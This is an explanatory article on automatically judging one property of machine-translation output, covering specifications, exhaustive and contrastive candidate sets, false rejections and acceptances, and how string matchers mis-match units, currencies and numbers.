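# Exhaustive and contrastive candidate sets: how to judge automatically whether a model output is correct on one property

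## Testing one property of an output

A single-property test checks one aspect of an AI system's output and ignores the rest. For example, a test might check only the unit of length in a German translation of "I ran 3 miles". If the unit is right, the output passes, even if the verb is clumsy and the word order odd. Machine translation has many tests of this kind. In these tests, as in question answering, mathematics grading and grammar tests, a program has to decide without human review whether an output is correct. To do this, it needs a stored record of what correct answers look like. The record can be a list of the acceptable answers or, where that list would be too long, a pair of one good answer and one bad one.

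### What an overall score misses

Evaluations of translation systems usually give a single score for overall quality. BLEU, a long-established metric, counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human reference translation. COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, predicts how a person would rate the translation. In both scores, a wrong unit is only one word among many. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, point out that a number error often affects only one token (a word or piece of a word), so the metric subtracts very little for it, however much the number matters to the reader.

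Sometimes the metric subtracts nothing. Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022), in *SALTED*, took an English sentence telling children to stay "at least six feet apart" and two German translations of it that differed only in the unit: six metres in one, six feet in the other. A version of COMET that works without a reference translation gave the wrong one 8.73 and the right one 6.00. That is a single sentence and an older model, but newer metrics have gaps of the same sort. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, built 1,031 pairs of English translations in which the second member contains one planted error, and scored them with word-overlap metrics, neural metrics and a GPT model acting as judge. None reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title, such as a duke turned into a king. (The study standardised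 each metric's score differences before comparing them, so some of these misses may be unusually small penalties and not missing ones.)

Even an error this small can break a test question. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined machine-translated versions of well-known benchmarks. They found a Danish mathematics problem in which Tim lives 3 km from his school, where the English original says 2 miles. The distance is nearly right, since 2 miles is 3.2 km, but any calculation that started from 2 now starts from 3. Across the items they studied, translation errors of all kinds were associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in model accuracy.

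Software engineers have long used behavioural testing, or black-box testing, in which they give a program inputs aimed at one function at a time and check the outputs without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to language processing with a method named CheckList, on the grounds that a single aggregate figure makes it hard to see where a model fails. CheckList's basic tool, the minimum functionality test, is a set of simple inputs aimed at one behaviour. On one such set about negation, a commercial sentiment classifier failed 76.4% of the time.

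Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, applied the minimum functionality test to translation, with separate tests for units, currencies, whole numbers, idioms and several other properties. In English-to-Spanish translation, the overall metrics and the whole-number test ranked the systems very differently. A commercial system came first on all three overall metrics but last on whole numbers. Its pass rate (the share of test items passed, weighted so that each distinct number counts equally) was roughly 84 to 88%, while all five open-source systems were above 93%. The commercial system scored lower because it wrote numbers with a comma, as in "12,577", which the test did not accept.

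### The parts of a test

Whether that comma is a mistake depends on a rule someone had to write beforehand. Naming that rule and the other parts of a test is useful. Ferrando and colleagues explain their method with the example of translating "I ran 3 miles" into German.

The *test item* is that sentence, together with whatever the checker needs in order to judge the output. The *tested property* is the translation of the physical unit. The *property value* is the piece of the input that carries the property, in this case the word "miles" without the "3". The output "Ich lief 5 Meilen" would therefore pass, and a different test would be needed to catch the wrong number. "Ich schlief 3 Meilen" (I slept 3 miles) would pass too. Ferrando and colleagues even ignore where the unit appears in the output. Testing only the unit makes the result useful because, when an item fails, the developer knows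 what went wrong, provided the checker has made no mistake.

Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, also judges one property at a time. Five small language models translated sentences between English and German, and Kaye scored only the number, date or time in each, ignoring other errors. Each could earn one point for the right value and one for the right format. A single verdict would combine these two properties, even though an output can be correct on one and not the other. For example, "5:30 PM" left unchanged in a German sentence is the right time in the wrong format.

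The *specification* is the written rule that says which behaviour counts as correct on the tested property. For example, "Ich lief 4,8 km" gives the right distance for a source that says three miles, but it is an error under the specification of Raunak and colleagues. They require the unit to stay unchanged and list "10 miles" becoming "16 km" as a violation, arguing that translation models cannot convert units reliably, especially in rare cases. *ACES* (2022), a collection of good and bad translations for testing translation metrics, accepts a full conversion. For a German sentence with "100 Fuß" (100 feet), its good translation has "30.5 metres", and its bad translations change only the amount or only the unit.

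Which rule is right depends on the purpose of the translation. An editor adapting a travel article for German readers would probably want the miles converted, while anyone translating the problem about Tim would want them left alone. The same output passes under one rule and fails under the other, and better checking software can't settle which verdict is right. "Ich lief 3 km" is wrong under both rules. The Spanish comma raises the same problem. Ferrando and colleagues note that it can be acceptable depending on the country, so the commercial system's poor result on whole numbers reflects the specification as much as the system.

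The *acceptable set* contains every answer that is correct under the specification, whether or not anyone has listed it. The *candidate set* contains the answers stored with the test item. For translating "miles" into German, Ferrando and colleagues give the candidate set {Meilen, mi}. The *matcher* is the procedure that compares an output with the candidate set and returns pass or fail. Here it searches the output for either string, ignoring case. "Ich lief 3 Meilen" passes because it contains "Meilen", and "Ich lief 3 km" fails because it contains neither string.

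### Two ways for the verdict to be wrong

Some verdicts will be wrong, because the candidate set is only an attempt to list the acceptable set and the matcher is fairly crude. A *false rejection* is a correct output marked as a fail. For example, if the candidate set held only "Meilen", the correct output "Ich lief 3 mi" would fail. A *false acceptance* is an incorrect output marked as a pass. Suppose the candidate set is {Meilen, mi}, the source sentence is "I ran 3 miles with Anna", and the output is "Ich lief 3 km mit Anna". The unit is wrong, but the output passes because a plain search for "mi" finds those letters inside "mit", the German word for "with". A matcher that accepted only whole words would reject this output.

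| | Matcher returns pass | Matcher returns fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Output correct on the tested property** | Right verdict: "Ich lief 3 Meilen" | **False rejection:** "Ich lief 3 mi", when the set holds only "Meilen" |
| **Output incorrect on the tested property** | **False acceptance:** "Ich lief 3 km mit Anna", when the matcher finds "mi" in "mit" | Right verdict: "Ich lief 3 km" |

False rejections lower a system's measured pass rate below its true value, and false acceptances raise it. These errors can cancel out, so an accurate pass rate does not prove that the individual verdicts are correct.

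Research papers mostly use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but the meanings vary between papers. Ferrando and colleagues call an item positive when it is marked as a pass, so their false positive is a wrong pass. Raunak and colleagues built programs that look for errors, and they call an output positive when the program flags it, so their false positive is a correct output flagged as an error. In one of their examples, the translation of a news sentence about a fire of 700 acres had "700 Morgen". They considered this correct, but the program flagged it because "Morgen" was missing from the list of translations for "acres". This is a false rejection in the table above, and Ferrando and colleagues would have counted it as a false *negative*. Comparing the two papers' false-positive rates would therefore mean comparing opposite errors.

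### Why one property is easier to judge than a whole sentence

Checking a complete translation against a list of all correct translations is infeasible for all but the shortest sentences. Even "I ran 3 miles" can be translated into German with two common verbs (*laufen* and *rennen*), two past tenses, the number as a digit or a word, and the unit in full or abbreviated. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sentences, not counting versions that move the distance to the front for emphasis ("Drei Meilen bin ich gelaufen"). Each further word with two independent translations doubles the count. The sentiment classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues tested were easier to check, because a classifier returns one of a few labels and the tester can write down the right one.

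Judging only the unit removes most of this variety. The choices of verb, tense and number no longer matter, so the sixteen sentences fall into two groups, those with "Meilen" and those with "mi". Two stored strings cover them all, along with any longer sentence in which "miles" must be translated as "Meilen" or "mi". Some properties have a few more forms. Tang and colleagues list seven for "2.82 billion" in Chinese, from plain digits to Chinese numerals, and a translation passes if it matches any of them.

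The reduction requires a property to appear as one continuous piece of text in both the source and the translation, and Ferrando and colleagues restrict their method to such properties. A unit of measurement meets this condition, but tense in German often does not. In "Ich bin 3 Meilen gelaufen", the two parts of the verb stand on either side of the distance, so there is no single string to look for.

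### Two kinds of candidate set

Even when the property appears in a single piece of the output, the list of acceptable answers may be too long to write, so Ferrando and colleagues distinguish two kinds of candidate set. The first is *exhaustive* or *near-exhaustive*. An exhaustive set contains every acceptable answer. This is easy for a web address, because the only correct translation is an exact copy. For units, numbers and currencies, they use near-exhaustive sets, such as {Meilen, mi}, which are meant to include every acceptable answer but may miss a few rare ones.

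The second kind of candidate set is *contrastive* and is used for idioms. "Break a leg" wishes an actor luck, and German has too many ways of wishing someone luck to list them all. The test therefore stores a *contrastive pair*, which consists of a desired answer, such as "viel Glück" (good luck), and an undesired answer, the *foil*, here the literal translation "brich dir ein Bein". An output passes if some stretch of it is at least as close in meaning to the desired answer as any stretch of it is to the foil.

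The main risk with a list is false rejection, because a correct answer missing from it will fail. A pair is more prone to false acceptance, because a wrong translation that resembles neither stored answer must still be matched to one of them and could be matched to the correct one.

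## How many acceptable answers there are

A list of acceptable answers works well only if it is nearly complete, which is harder to achieve when there are more acceptable answers. The four-word sentence "I ran 3 miles" has at least sixteen German translations. Two research groups have tried to write down every correct translation of longer, ordinary sentences, and each produced an enormous list that still missed many of them.

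### Whole sentences

*HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) describes a tool in which annotators type alternatives for short phrases and then combine them, so they don't have to type whole translations. The paper's example is the Spanish phrase "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi". The annotator starts with a "card" for "primer ministro", which holds "prime minister", "prime-minister", "PM", "head of government" and "premier" (the published list ends in "etc."). A card for the name holds "Silvio Berlusconi" and "Berlusconi", and a card for "italiano" holds only "Italian".

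Two more patterns cover "the Italian prime minister", one with "Italian" before the title and one with "of Italy" after it. With five titles in each pattern, there are 10 phrases. Another three patterns put the name before the title, after it with a comma, or after it without one. The 13 typed entries therefore produce 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 translations. The linked cards form a network in which each path gives one translation.

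Dreyer and Marcu's annotators built English networks for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. Native speakers of Arabic or Chinese needed about 2 hours per sentence, while native English speakers, who worked from an existing English translation, needed 2.5 hours. The table gives the median number of translations per sentence.

| Networks combined | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
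| One annotator | 1.5 million | 5.2 million |
| Two annotators | 47 million | 110 million |
| All annotators | 21 billion | 26 billion |
| All annotators, merged phrase by phrase | 210 billion | 850 billion |

In the last row, a subject from one annotator could combine with a predicate from another, producing sentences that neither had entered, such as "the approval level was practically zero".

Even so, the networks missed translations that people write. Each sentence already had four human translations, made without the tool. Dreyer and Marcu found that turning one of these into the nearest path in the network took edits averaging 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. In a 24-word sentence, that is four or five words for Arabic and about eight for Chinese. About half of the edits were needed only because annotators had not marked small words such as "the" and "of"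 as optional, had left out obvious equivalents ("so" and "accordingly"), or had spelled a name differently.

Adding a third annotator's network changed the distances by no more than 1%, and Dreyer and Marcu concluded that two or three annotators are enough. This is defensible for their purpose, because HyTER scores a translation by its distance from the nearest path, and machine translations were nearly twice as far away as human ones. But a pass-or-fail matcher gives no credit for near misses, so it wrongly rejects a correct translation that is one word away from the nearest path. The most likely explanation for both findings is that annotators forget the same wordings, so a third person adds many paths but few of the missing ones.

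The size of a list is a poor guide to its completeness. For the same Chinese sentences, native Chinese speakers built networks with a median of 100,000 paths, while English speakers who could consult four existing translations built networks with a median of 7.8 billion. In *Automated Paraphrase Lattice Creation for HyTER Machine Translation Evaluation*, Apidianaki, Wisniewski and colleagues (2018) later built networks automatically from a paraphrase database and reached medians above 10²⁷. Scores from the automatic networks correlated with the amount of human correction a translation needed about as well as scores from the manual networks did for Arabic (0.67 for both), and less well for Chinese (0.62 against 0.67).

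Larger lists can also include more wrong answers. In one of the automatic networks, "Matt Damon downplays diversity in filmmaking" can become "Matt Damon belittles pluralism in cinema", which is a different claim. Manual networks have errors too. Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the 1,836 paths closest to actual translations. For about 10% of the paths, none of the three judged the English fully grammatical.

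Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, tried Dreyer and Marcu's interface for Czech and found it cumbersome, because inflection keeps Czech phrases from combining freely. Their example is "The city council approved a new regulation", with two ways of naming the council, three verbs and three words for the regulation. In English any choice goes with any other, giving 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 sentences.

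Czech also has 18 acceptable answers, but the words change form. The two subjects differ in gender and the verb has to agree, so the three verbs need six forms. Each verb also takes its object in a different case, so the three objects need nine. "A new regulation" is "nový předpis" after one verb, "novému předpisu" after another and "novým předpisem" after the third. An annotator who typed all these forms into cards and let them combine freely would get 2 × 6 × 9 = 108 strings, 90 of them ungrammatical.

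Bojar and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that attaches conditions to each piece, such as "feminine" or "accusative", and combines only the pieces that fit. Six translators used it on 50 English sentences, spending at most two hours on each. The dataset, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), contains 15,431,447 Czech sentences, or about 300,000 for each English sentence.

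For 25 of the sentences, Bojar and colleagues compared lists made by two translators. Of all the translations on either list, an average of only 4.4% were on both. The figure was below 10% for all but two very short sentences.

### Estimating what both lists missed

When two lists overlap so little, both must be missing a lot. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can estimate how much. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

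The same reasoning applies to lists of translations. Suppose list A has *a* answers, list B has *b*, and *m* answers are on both. The share of list B that is also on list A is *m*/*b*. If the two lists are independent, this should be close to *a*/*N*, list A's share of all *N* acceptable answers. Setting the two equal gives *N* = *ab*/*m*.

Two lists of *n* answers that share *m* have 2*n* − *m* different answers between them. For Czech, the ratio *m*/(2*n* − *m*) is 0.044, so *m* is about 0.084*n*. The estimated total is *n*²/*m*, or about 11.9*n*. Each list would then hold about 8% of the acceptable translations, and the two together about 16%.

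This figure is rough because 4.4% is an average over sentences and the real lists differed in size. Translators who used the tool's programming interface averaged about 255,000 translations per sentence, while those who used its web page averaged about 49,000. If one list is five times as long as the other and the ratio is still 4.4%, the longer list holds about 25% of the total and the shorter one about 5%.

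The estimates also probably make the lists look more complete than they are. The formula assumes that an answer on one list is no likelier than any other to be on the second, but people tend to think of the same common phrasings first. Common answers then appear on both lists, which raises *m* and lowers the estimated total. In *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) paid people online to name US states, and California, New York and Texas were among those that tended to come early. When answers differ this much in popularity, an estimate that treats them as equally likely gives only a lower bound on the total.

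Bojar and colleagues' translators had a further reason to agree, because they could all consult up to four existing Czech translations of each sentence. Disease registers have the same problem. According to *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, doctors are more likely to report severe and chronic cases. If those cases are also more likely to appear in a second register, the two registers overlap more and reporting looks more complete than it is.

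Wrong entries, by contrast, make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) works out a simple case in which one list is complete and correct and the other contains some errors. If 80% of the second list is correct, the estimate is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the true total. The estimate is also too high when two people divide the work. If one lists full unit names and the other lists abbreviations, the lists have no entries in common and the formula has no finite answer. You can't tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources.

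A list that contains 8% of the acceptable answers is not near-exhaustive, but it may match more than 8% of a system's correct outputs, because the listed answers tend to be the common ones.

### Shorter sentences

Shorter sentences have fewer acceptable answers, but still a lot. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from essays by language learners and paid people online to correct the grammar. Many corrections turned up only rarely, which suggests that many others never turned up at all. Choshen and Abend used a statistical method developed for counting undiscovered gene variants to estimate the total, and got an average of 1,351 different corrections per sentence. When other annotators checked a sample, they judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of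 the time, so the variety did not come mostly from careless mistakes. The estimate for rewriting a sentence in simpler words was 2,636.

Listing whole translations becomes practical when the sentences are very simple. The language-learning company Duolingo marks learners' translations against stored lists, and Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues released some of these lists for research in *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education* (2020). In the training data, an English prompt had on average 56 accepted translations in Vietnamese, 132 in Portuguese and 342 in Japanese. For the prompt "is my explanation clear?", an optional article, two possible nouns and two possible verbs give eight Portuguese versions before counting changes in word order. Duolingo's staff maintain the lists by hand and can test them on learners' answers, but Mayhew and colleagues still call the work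 laborious and expect that the lists could be improved.

### What makes a property listable

When a test judges a single property, the candidate set corresponds to one of Dreyer and Marcu's cards, not to a whole network. Even single cards differ in how complete they can be. In the Berlusconi example, the card for "prime minister" ends in "etc.", and the card for "italiano" is no longer complete if somebody writes "of Italy".

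A property's acceptable forms are easiest to list when they belong to a closed class, a small set that speakers don't freely add to. Choshen and Abend make this distinction for grammar errors, where a wrong plural ending has few valid corrections but a badly chosen verb may have many. Each form also needs to be one continuous stretch of text. A unit of measurement meets this requirement, but a German past tense is often split across the sentence.

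A list of acceptable answers also works better when the correct form depends little on the rest of the sentence. In the Czech example, the word "new" takes five different forms, and a plain list of all five would accept any of them in the wrong place. That does no harm if the test ignores inflection, but it makes the list useless for testing inflection. The tester also has to settle the specification before writing the list, for example by deciding whether "12,577" is an acceptable way to write a Spanish number.

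A web address, which only has to be copied, meets all of these conditions. Ferrando and colleagues found a Spanish system that changed "www.scientificjournal.org" to "www.cientificojournal.org", which any reader would agree is an error.

A currency can be written in more ways, but still only a few. For "EUR" in Spanish, Ferrando and colleagues accept the code, "euro", "euros" and the symbol "€". The symbol "$" can stand for US, Canadian or Australian dollars, so a tester would probably leave it off the list of accepted answers for a sentence that compares two of these currencies. Raunak and colleagues' specification allows symbols in general, which is reasonable for most sentences but not for that one.

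How many forms of a large number are acceptable depends heavily on the specification. In Spanish, "200 billion" can be "200.000 millones", "200 mil millones" or the digits in full. Raunak and colleagues require a large number written in words to keep the same denomination, so that trillions do not become millions. Taken literally, that rule does not suit Spanish, where "billón" means a million million, or Chinese, which groups large numbers by ten thousand and a hundred million. Tang and colleagues use a looser rule and accept seven Chinese forms of "2.82 billion". Once the tester has chosen a rule, the acceptable forms are few and predictable, but people and programs still miss some of them. When Ferrando and colleagues checked verdicts by hand, they found the most false rejections among large numbers, currencies and units.

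A person's name can be easy or hard to check, depending on the target language. Ferrando and colleagues treat names as text to copy, which suits German and Spanish. Japanese writers usually respell foreign names by sound, and several spellings may be in use. "Stephen" is often スティーブン or スティーヴン, but the basketball player Stephen Curry, who pronounces his name differently, is ステフィン. Japanese people's own names are harder still, because a woman called Yuko may write her name 裕子, 優子, 祐子 or in several other ways. Only one is right for her, and an English sentence rarely contains the information needed to choose it. A tester could use only famous people, whose Japanese spelling is easy to look up, or accept any standard spelling by sound. Without such a decision, the list of accepted answers cannot be reliable, even though a name is short and continuous.

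Idioms meet almost none of the conditions. For "over the moon" in Spanish, Ferrando and colleagues store "muy emocionado" (very excited) as the desired answer. "Contentísimo", "loco de alegría" and "en el séptimo cielo" could also be right, depending on who is speaking and how formally. A translator can also express the joy with a verb, as in "se alegró muchísimo", in which case the words that carry the idiom's meaning no longer replace one fixed phrase.

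For properties in between, a tester can ask two people to list acceptable answers separately, then estimate the total from how much the lists overlap. For short lists, a common variant of the capture-recapture formula adds one to each count: *N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of answers on both. If each person lists five forms of a currency and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 6.2, and the combined list already has six. If each person lists five translations of an idiom and only one is on both lists, the estimate is 17, and the combined list has nine. Estimates from counts this small are rough, and both will tend to be too low because people often think of the same answers, but the currency's forms are clearly worth listing and the idiom's translations are not.

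## Building a list of acceptable answers and matching against it

Even for a property with few correct forms, such as a unit or a currency, the first step is to write the specification.

### Writing the rule

Raunak and colleagues wrote rules for seven kinds of translation error. Two of the rules, on missing and invented content, concern the whole sentence. The other five concern a particular word or number.

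| Property | What the translation must do | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical units | Keep the same unit; abbreviations count as correct | yards → Meters |
| Currencies | Keep the same currency; symbols and full names count as correct | USD → € |
| Large numbers in words | Keep the same denomination | trillions → millions |
| Web terms | Copy the address exactly | www.bbc.en → www.bbc.de |
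| Numerical values | Keep the same value; the time format, separators, decimal mark and number system may change | 24.70 → 2,470 |

The ban on converting units keeps the list short. If "10 miles" may only be translated as "10 Meilen" or "10 mi", the tester can list the units alone. If a conversion also counts as correct, the tester can't just add "km", because "10 km" would then pass. The list would have to include the number too, so every distance would need its own list. Since 10 miles is 16.09 km, the tester would also have to decide whether to accept "16 km", "16,1 km" and "rund 16 km" (about 16 km).

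A test also has to specify which separators are acceptable in numbers. For the decimal 4200.4, Ferrando and colleagues accept both "4200,4" and "4.200,4" in German, and they let the test writer decide whether to allow the added point. The right choice can differ between numbers in the same document. Tang and colleagues require exact copies of employee numbers, phone numbers and patent numbers, so a comma that would be acceptable in a price makes an employee number wrong.

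Rules also differ on whether to accept numbers written as words. Raunak and colleagues accept "zwölf" for "12". Kaye rejects a translation that turns 14.02.2023 into "fourteenth of February twenty twenty three", calling it technically correct but unlikely to be acceptable in most circumstances.

Sometimes the rule requires one wording out of several good ones. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives the example of "pull request", a software development term that Spanish-speaking programmers leave in English. If a client's glossary prescribes the English term, "solicitud de extracción" is an error even though a reader would understand it, and a list containing only "pull request" is complete by definition. Other glossaries only offer guidance on vocabulary, as *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points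 out. For those, a list with one entry is usually too short.

### Tables and functions

For units, Raunak and colleagues wrote a transformation table by hand. Each row lists the acceptable German forms of one English unit. For example, "mm" has "Millimeter", "Millimetern" and "mm", and "mile" has "Meile" and "Meilen". The rows cover length, area, weight, volume and temperature. Compound units don't need separate rows, since the row for "km" is enough to catch a translation that changes "km/hr" to "miles/hr". A second table covers 20 currencies.

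Nobody can write a row for every number, so the program builds the list for numerical values as it checks each sentence. It takes the digits from the source, removes the separators and applies functions that produce acceptable variants. One function changes the time format, for example from 2:00 to 14:00. Others swap the day and the month, change the separators or write the number as a word.

Functions like these can accept wrong answers. If the time function ignores "a.m.", a translation that changes a 2 a.m. departure to 14:00 will pass. Dates are worse, because 3/7/1986 means 3 July in Britain and 7 March in the United States. Swapping the two numbers is right when converting an American date for a British reader, but wrong if the date was already British.

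Functions can also miss correct forms. In one news sentence, "1.1/2 hours" was correctly translated as "eineinhalb Stunden" (one and a half hours), but the program misread the fraction and flagged an error. In the final check of the numerical program, 5 of the 67 outputs it flagged were actually correct, and all 5 involved fractions in unusual forms.

Kaye uses software libraries to read the date, time or number in the translation and compares the result with a human translation, instead of generating every acceptable way to write the value. A separate check tests whether the format suits the language. Reading the value saves the tester from thinking of every format, but a correct form that the library can't read earns no points. The written-out dates failed for this reason, so both the software and the rule's author enforced that part of the rule.

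Other researchers write their lists by hand, even for numbers. Tang and colleagues listed every translation they considered possible for numbers in Chinese and English business texts. Their English list for the Chinese term meaning "a quarter" contains "1/4", "one-fourth", "one fourth", "one in four", "1 in 4", "quarter" and the fraction symbol.

Some of the other lists have surprising gaps. For a Chinese phrase meaning seven million pixels, the published list contains "7.0 MP", "7.0 megapixel", "7.0-megapixel" and "7 megapixels". A translation with "a 7-megapixel camera", probably the most natural English phrase, would fail because it contains none of these. The list for −105 has "minus 105" but not "negative 105".

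### Correcting the list with real translations

A good way to find such gaps is to run the list on real translations and read the ones that fail. Raunak and colleagues did this for their unit table with a million English news sentences and their German translations. In each round, people checked 100 randomly chosen outputs that the program had flagged as errors.

| Round | Change before this round | Flagged outputs that were real errors |
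|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 72% |
| 2 | Check a unit only if a number comes before it | 94% |
| 3 | Add and correct table entries | 100% |

Many of the false rejections in the first round came from figures of speech and rough distances. In one sentence about cameras watching "every inch" of a street, the phrase was translated as "jeden Zentimeter" (every centimetre), which is good German. The program was therefore changed to check only units with a number before them, in digits or words. The false rejections in the second round came from translations missing from the table, such as "Morgen" for "acres".

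The restriction to numbers also makes the program miss real errors. For example, it would no longer flag a change from "a few miles from the border" to "a few metres from the border". Raunak and colleagues accept this in return for reliable flags, but they don't estimate how many errors the program misses. The percentages in the table cover only flagged outputs, so they don't measure false acceptances.

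This tradeoff is sensible for their purpose, which was to find rare errors in very large collections of ordinary text. In such collections, even a low rate of false rejection can produce more false alarms than real errors. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 translations have a wrong unit, and that a program catches all of them but also rejects 1% of the correct translations. It will flag 100 real errors and 999 correct translations. The tradeoff is less suitable for a test in which every sentence contains a unit and a tenth of the outputs have the wrong one, because the tester mainly wants an accurate pass rate, and a missed error distorts that rate as much as a false alarm does.

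A perfect score on 100 outputs also leaves some doubt, since a program with a true error rate of up to about 3% could get it by luck. Raunak and colleagues ran a further check on 250,000 new sentences from a different translation system. The unit program flagged 33 outputs, all of them real errors.

A program can also use the finished table to create new test items. Because the table lists which units measure length and which measure area, the program can replace "mm" with "feet" in a sentence and look up what the translation should contain. Raunak and colleagues made 204,029 new sentences about units this way and found 4,503 more errors in their own research system.

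### Asking a language model for the list

Ferrando and colleagues replaced the hand-written table with a prompt to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in May 2023. In the prompt, they describe the model as a translator between the two languages and ask for as many valid translations of a property value as it can give, or "NA" if it can't give any. They include three examples of good lists. In the German prompt for currencies, the EUR list has only the symbol, the code and the word "Euro". The GBP list also has several names for the pound, including "Pfund", "britisches Pfund" and the English name. The USD list has seven entries: the symbol, the code, "Dollar" and four longer names, such as "US-Dollar".

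The examples are meant to encourage complete lists, including inflected forms such as "amerikanischer" and "amerikanische". However, several entries are redundant because the matcher passes any output that contains a listed string. Any output that contains "US-Dollar" or "amerikanische Dollar" also contains "Dollar", so the seven entries for USD match the same outputs as "$", "USD" and "Dollar" alone.

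The short entries also match the wrong currencies. "Dollar" matches "kanadische Dollar", and "Pfund" matches Egyptian pounds. A tester who needs to tell these apart has to remove the short entry, but then a plain "20 Dollar" will fail, even when it's obvious which dollar is meant.

The prompt contains only the property value, without the sentence around it. For "minutes", a model could therefore add "Protokoll", the German word for the minutes of a meeting, to the list. Including the sentence would help, but the tester would then need a list for every sentence rather than for every value.

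That would add a lot of work for some properties. Ferrando and colleagues generated 1,000 test sentences for each property, but these contained only about 52 different currencies, compared with 159 units and 769 decimal numbers. A person could check 52 lists in an afternoon and reuse them for every translation system. For 769 decimals, a function that changes the separators is probably better than a language model.

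A current language model would probably miss fewer forms than one from 2023. But newer projects on numbers and terms have tried other methods instead of repeating the prompt with a better model. Tang and colleagues wrote their lists by hand in 2025, and Kaye used software libraries in 2026.

Dahan and colleagues studied technical terms in scientific texts translated from English to French, starting from a glossary of 1,642 concepts. Their rule-based program generates further forms of each term by substituting synonyms, changing the word order or dropping a modifier, and it searches for more while processing a document.

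One argument against fixed lists is that they can't be complete, because writers create new forms of a term as they write. A paper that introduces an "automatic translation system" may later call it a "translation system". The French "système de traduction" is then correct, even though the glossary has only the longer term. This argument applies well to technical terms, which often have several words, but less well to units, because a writer rarely invents a new way to say "miles".

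*TermJudge* (2026), a metric for the same kind of text, immediately accepts answers that match the stored form. It uses a language model to judge the remaining answers rather than to write the list.

### Searching the output

The matcher that Ferrando and colleagues use passes any output that contains a listed string, in upper or lower case.

In *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024) apply the same rule to the names of books, films, places and other things, using lists of valid names that people have checked. Copying the original name or applying a spelling rule would not work here, since the Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye*, for example, is *Il giovane Holden*.

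Substring matching can give wrong verdicts even when the list is correct. For example, the "mi" in "mit" is counted as miles. Currency codes have the same problem. "Der Ingenieur verdient 5.000 Dollar" (the engineer earns 5,000 dollars) passes a test for euros because "Ingenieur" contains "eur", and the German word "Ausdruck" (expression) contains "usd".

Longer entries can also match inside a different word or number. In German, "Kilometer" contains "Meter", so a translation that turns 10 metres into 10 kilometres passes. In Spanish, "centímetros" contains "metros". A search for "200 Milliarden" (200 billion) also matches "1.200 Milliarden", which is six times as much.

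The table by Raunak and colleagues lists "m" as a translation of "meter", and their program doesn't require a space on either side of the German form. Taken literally, this rule accepts "Der Baum ist 10 Fuß hoch" (the tree is 10 feet tall) as a translation of "The tree is 10 metres tall", because "Baum" ends in "m". Not requiring spaces fits their aim of avoiding false rejections, since it accepts "10km" as well as "10 km". A test that measures pass rates would need a stricter rule, especially for long outputs. Almost any German paragraph contains the word "mit", so if the list for miles included "mi", almost any paragraph would pass.

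### Repairing the matcher

Accepting only whole words fixes the problems with "mit", "Ingenieur" and "Kilometer", but it also rejects some correct outputs. In most programming languages, the search pattern for word boundaries counts both digits and letters as parts of a word, so it treats "3mi" as a single word and doesn't find "mi" in it. German compounds such as "Dreimeilenlauf" (three-mile run) fail for a similar reason.

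Currency symbols cause the opposite problem. The pattern doesn't treat "€" as part of a word, so a whole-word search for "€" finds nothing in "20 €". It also treats the full stop in "1.200 Milliarden" as a boundary, so a search for "200 Milliarden" wrongly matches. Numbers need a separate rule that rejects a match if another digit comes before it, either directly or with only a point or comma in between.

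Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so in 3マイル走った (ran 3 miles) the pattern finds no boundary on either side of マイル (mile). A plain search finds the word, but also finds it inside スマイル (smile).

For units, the tester can instead require a number directly before the match. Any number should count, because requiring the right one would test two properties at once. The matcher must also check that no letter follows the unit. Otherwise "Ich lief 3 km in 30 Minuten" would pass a test for miles, because "30 Minuten" begins with "30 Mi".

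The table below compares the three rules, all using the candidate set {Meilen, mi}. The rule in the last column requires digits, then an optional space or hyphen, then a listed form with no letter after it. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

| Output | Unit correct? | Anywhere in the text | Whole word | Directly after digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ich lief mit ihr 3 km (I ran 3 km with her) | No | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
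| Ich lief 3 km, um Meilen zu sammeln (… to collect air miles) | No | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
| Ich lief 3mi | Yes | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Ich lief drei Meilen | Yes | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Ich gewann den Dreimeilenlauf (I won the three-mile run) | Yes | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |

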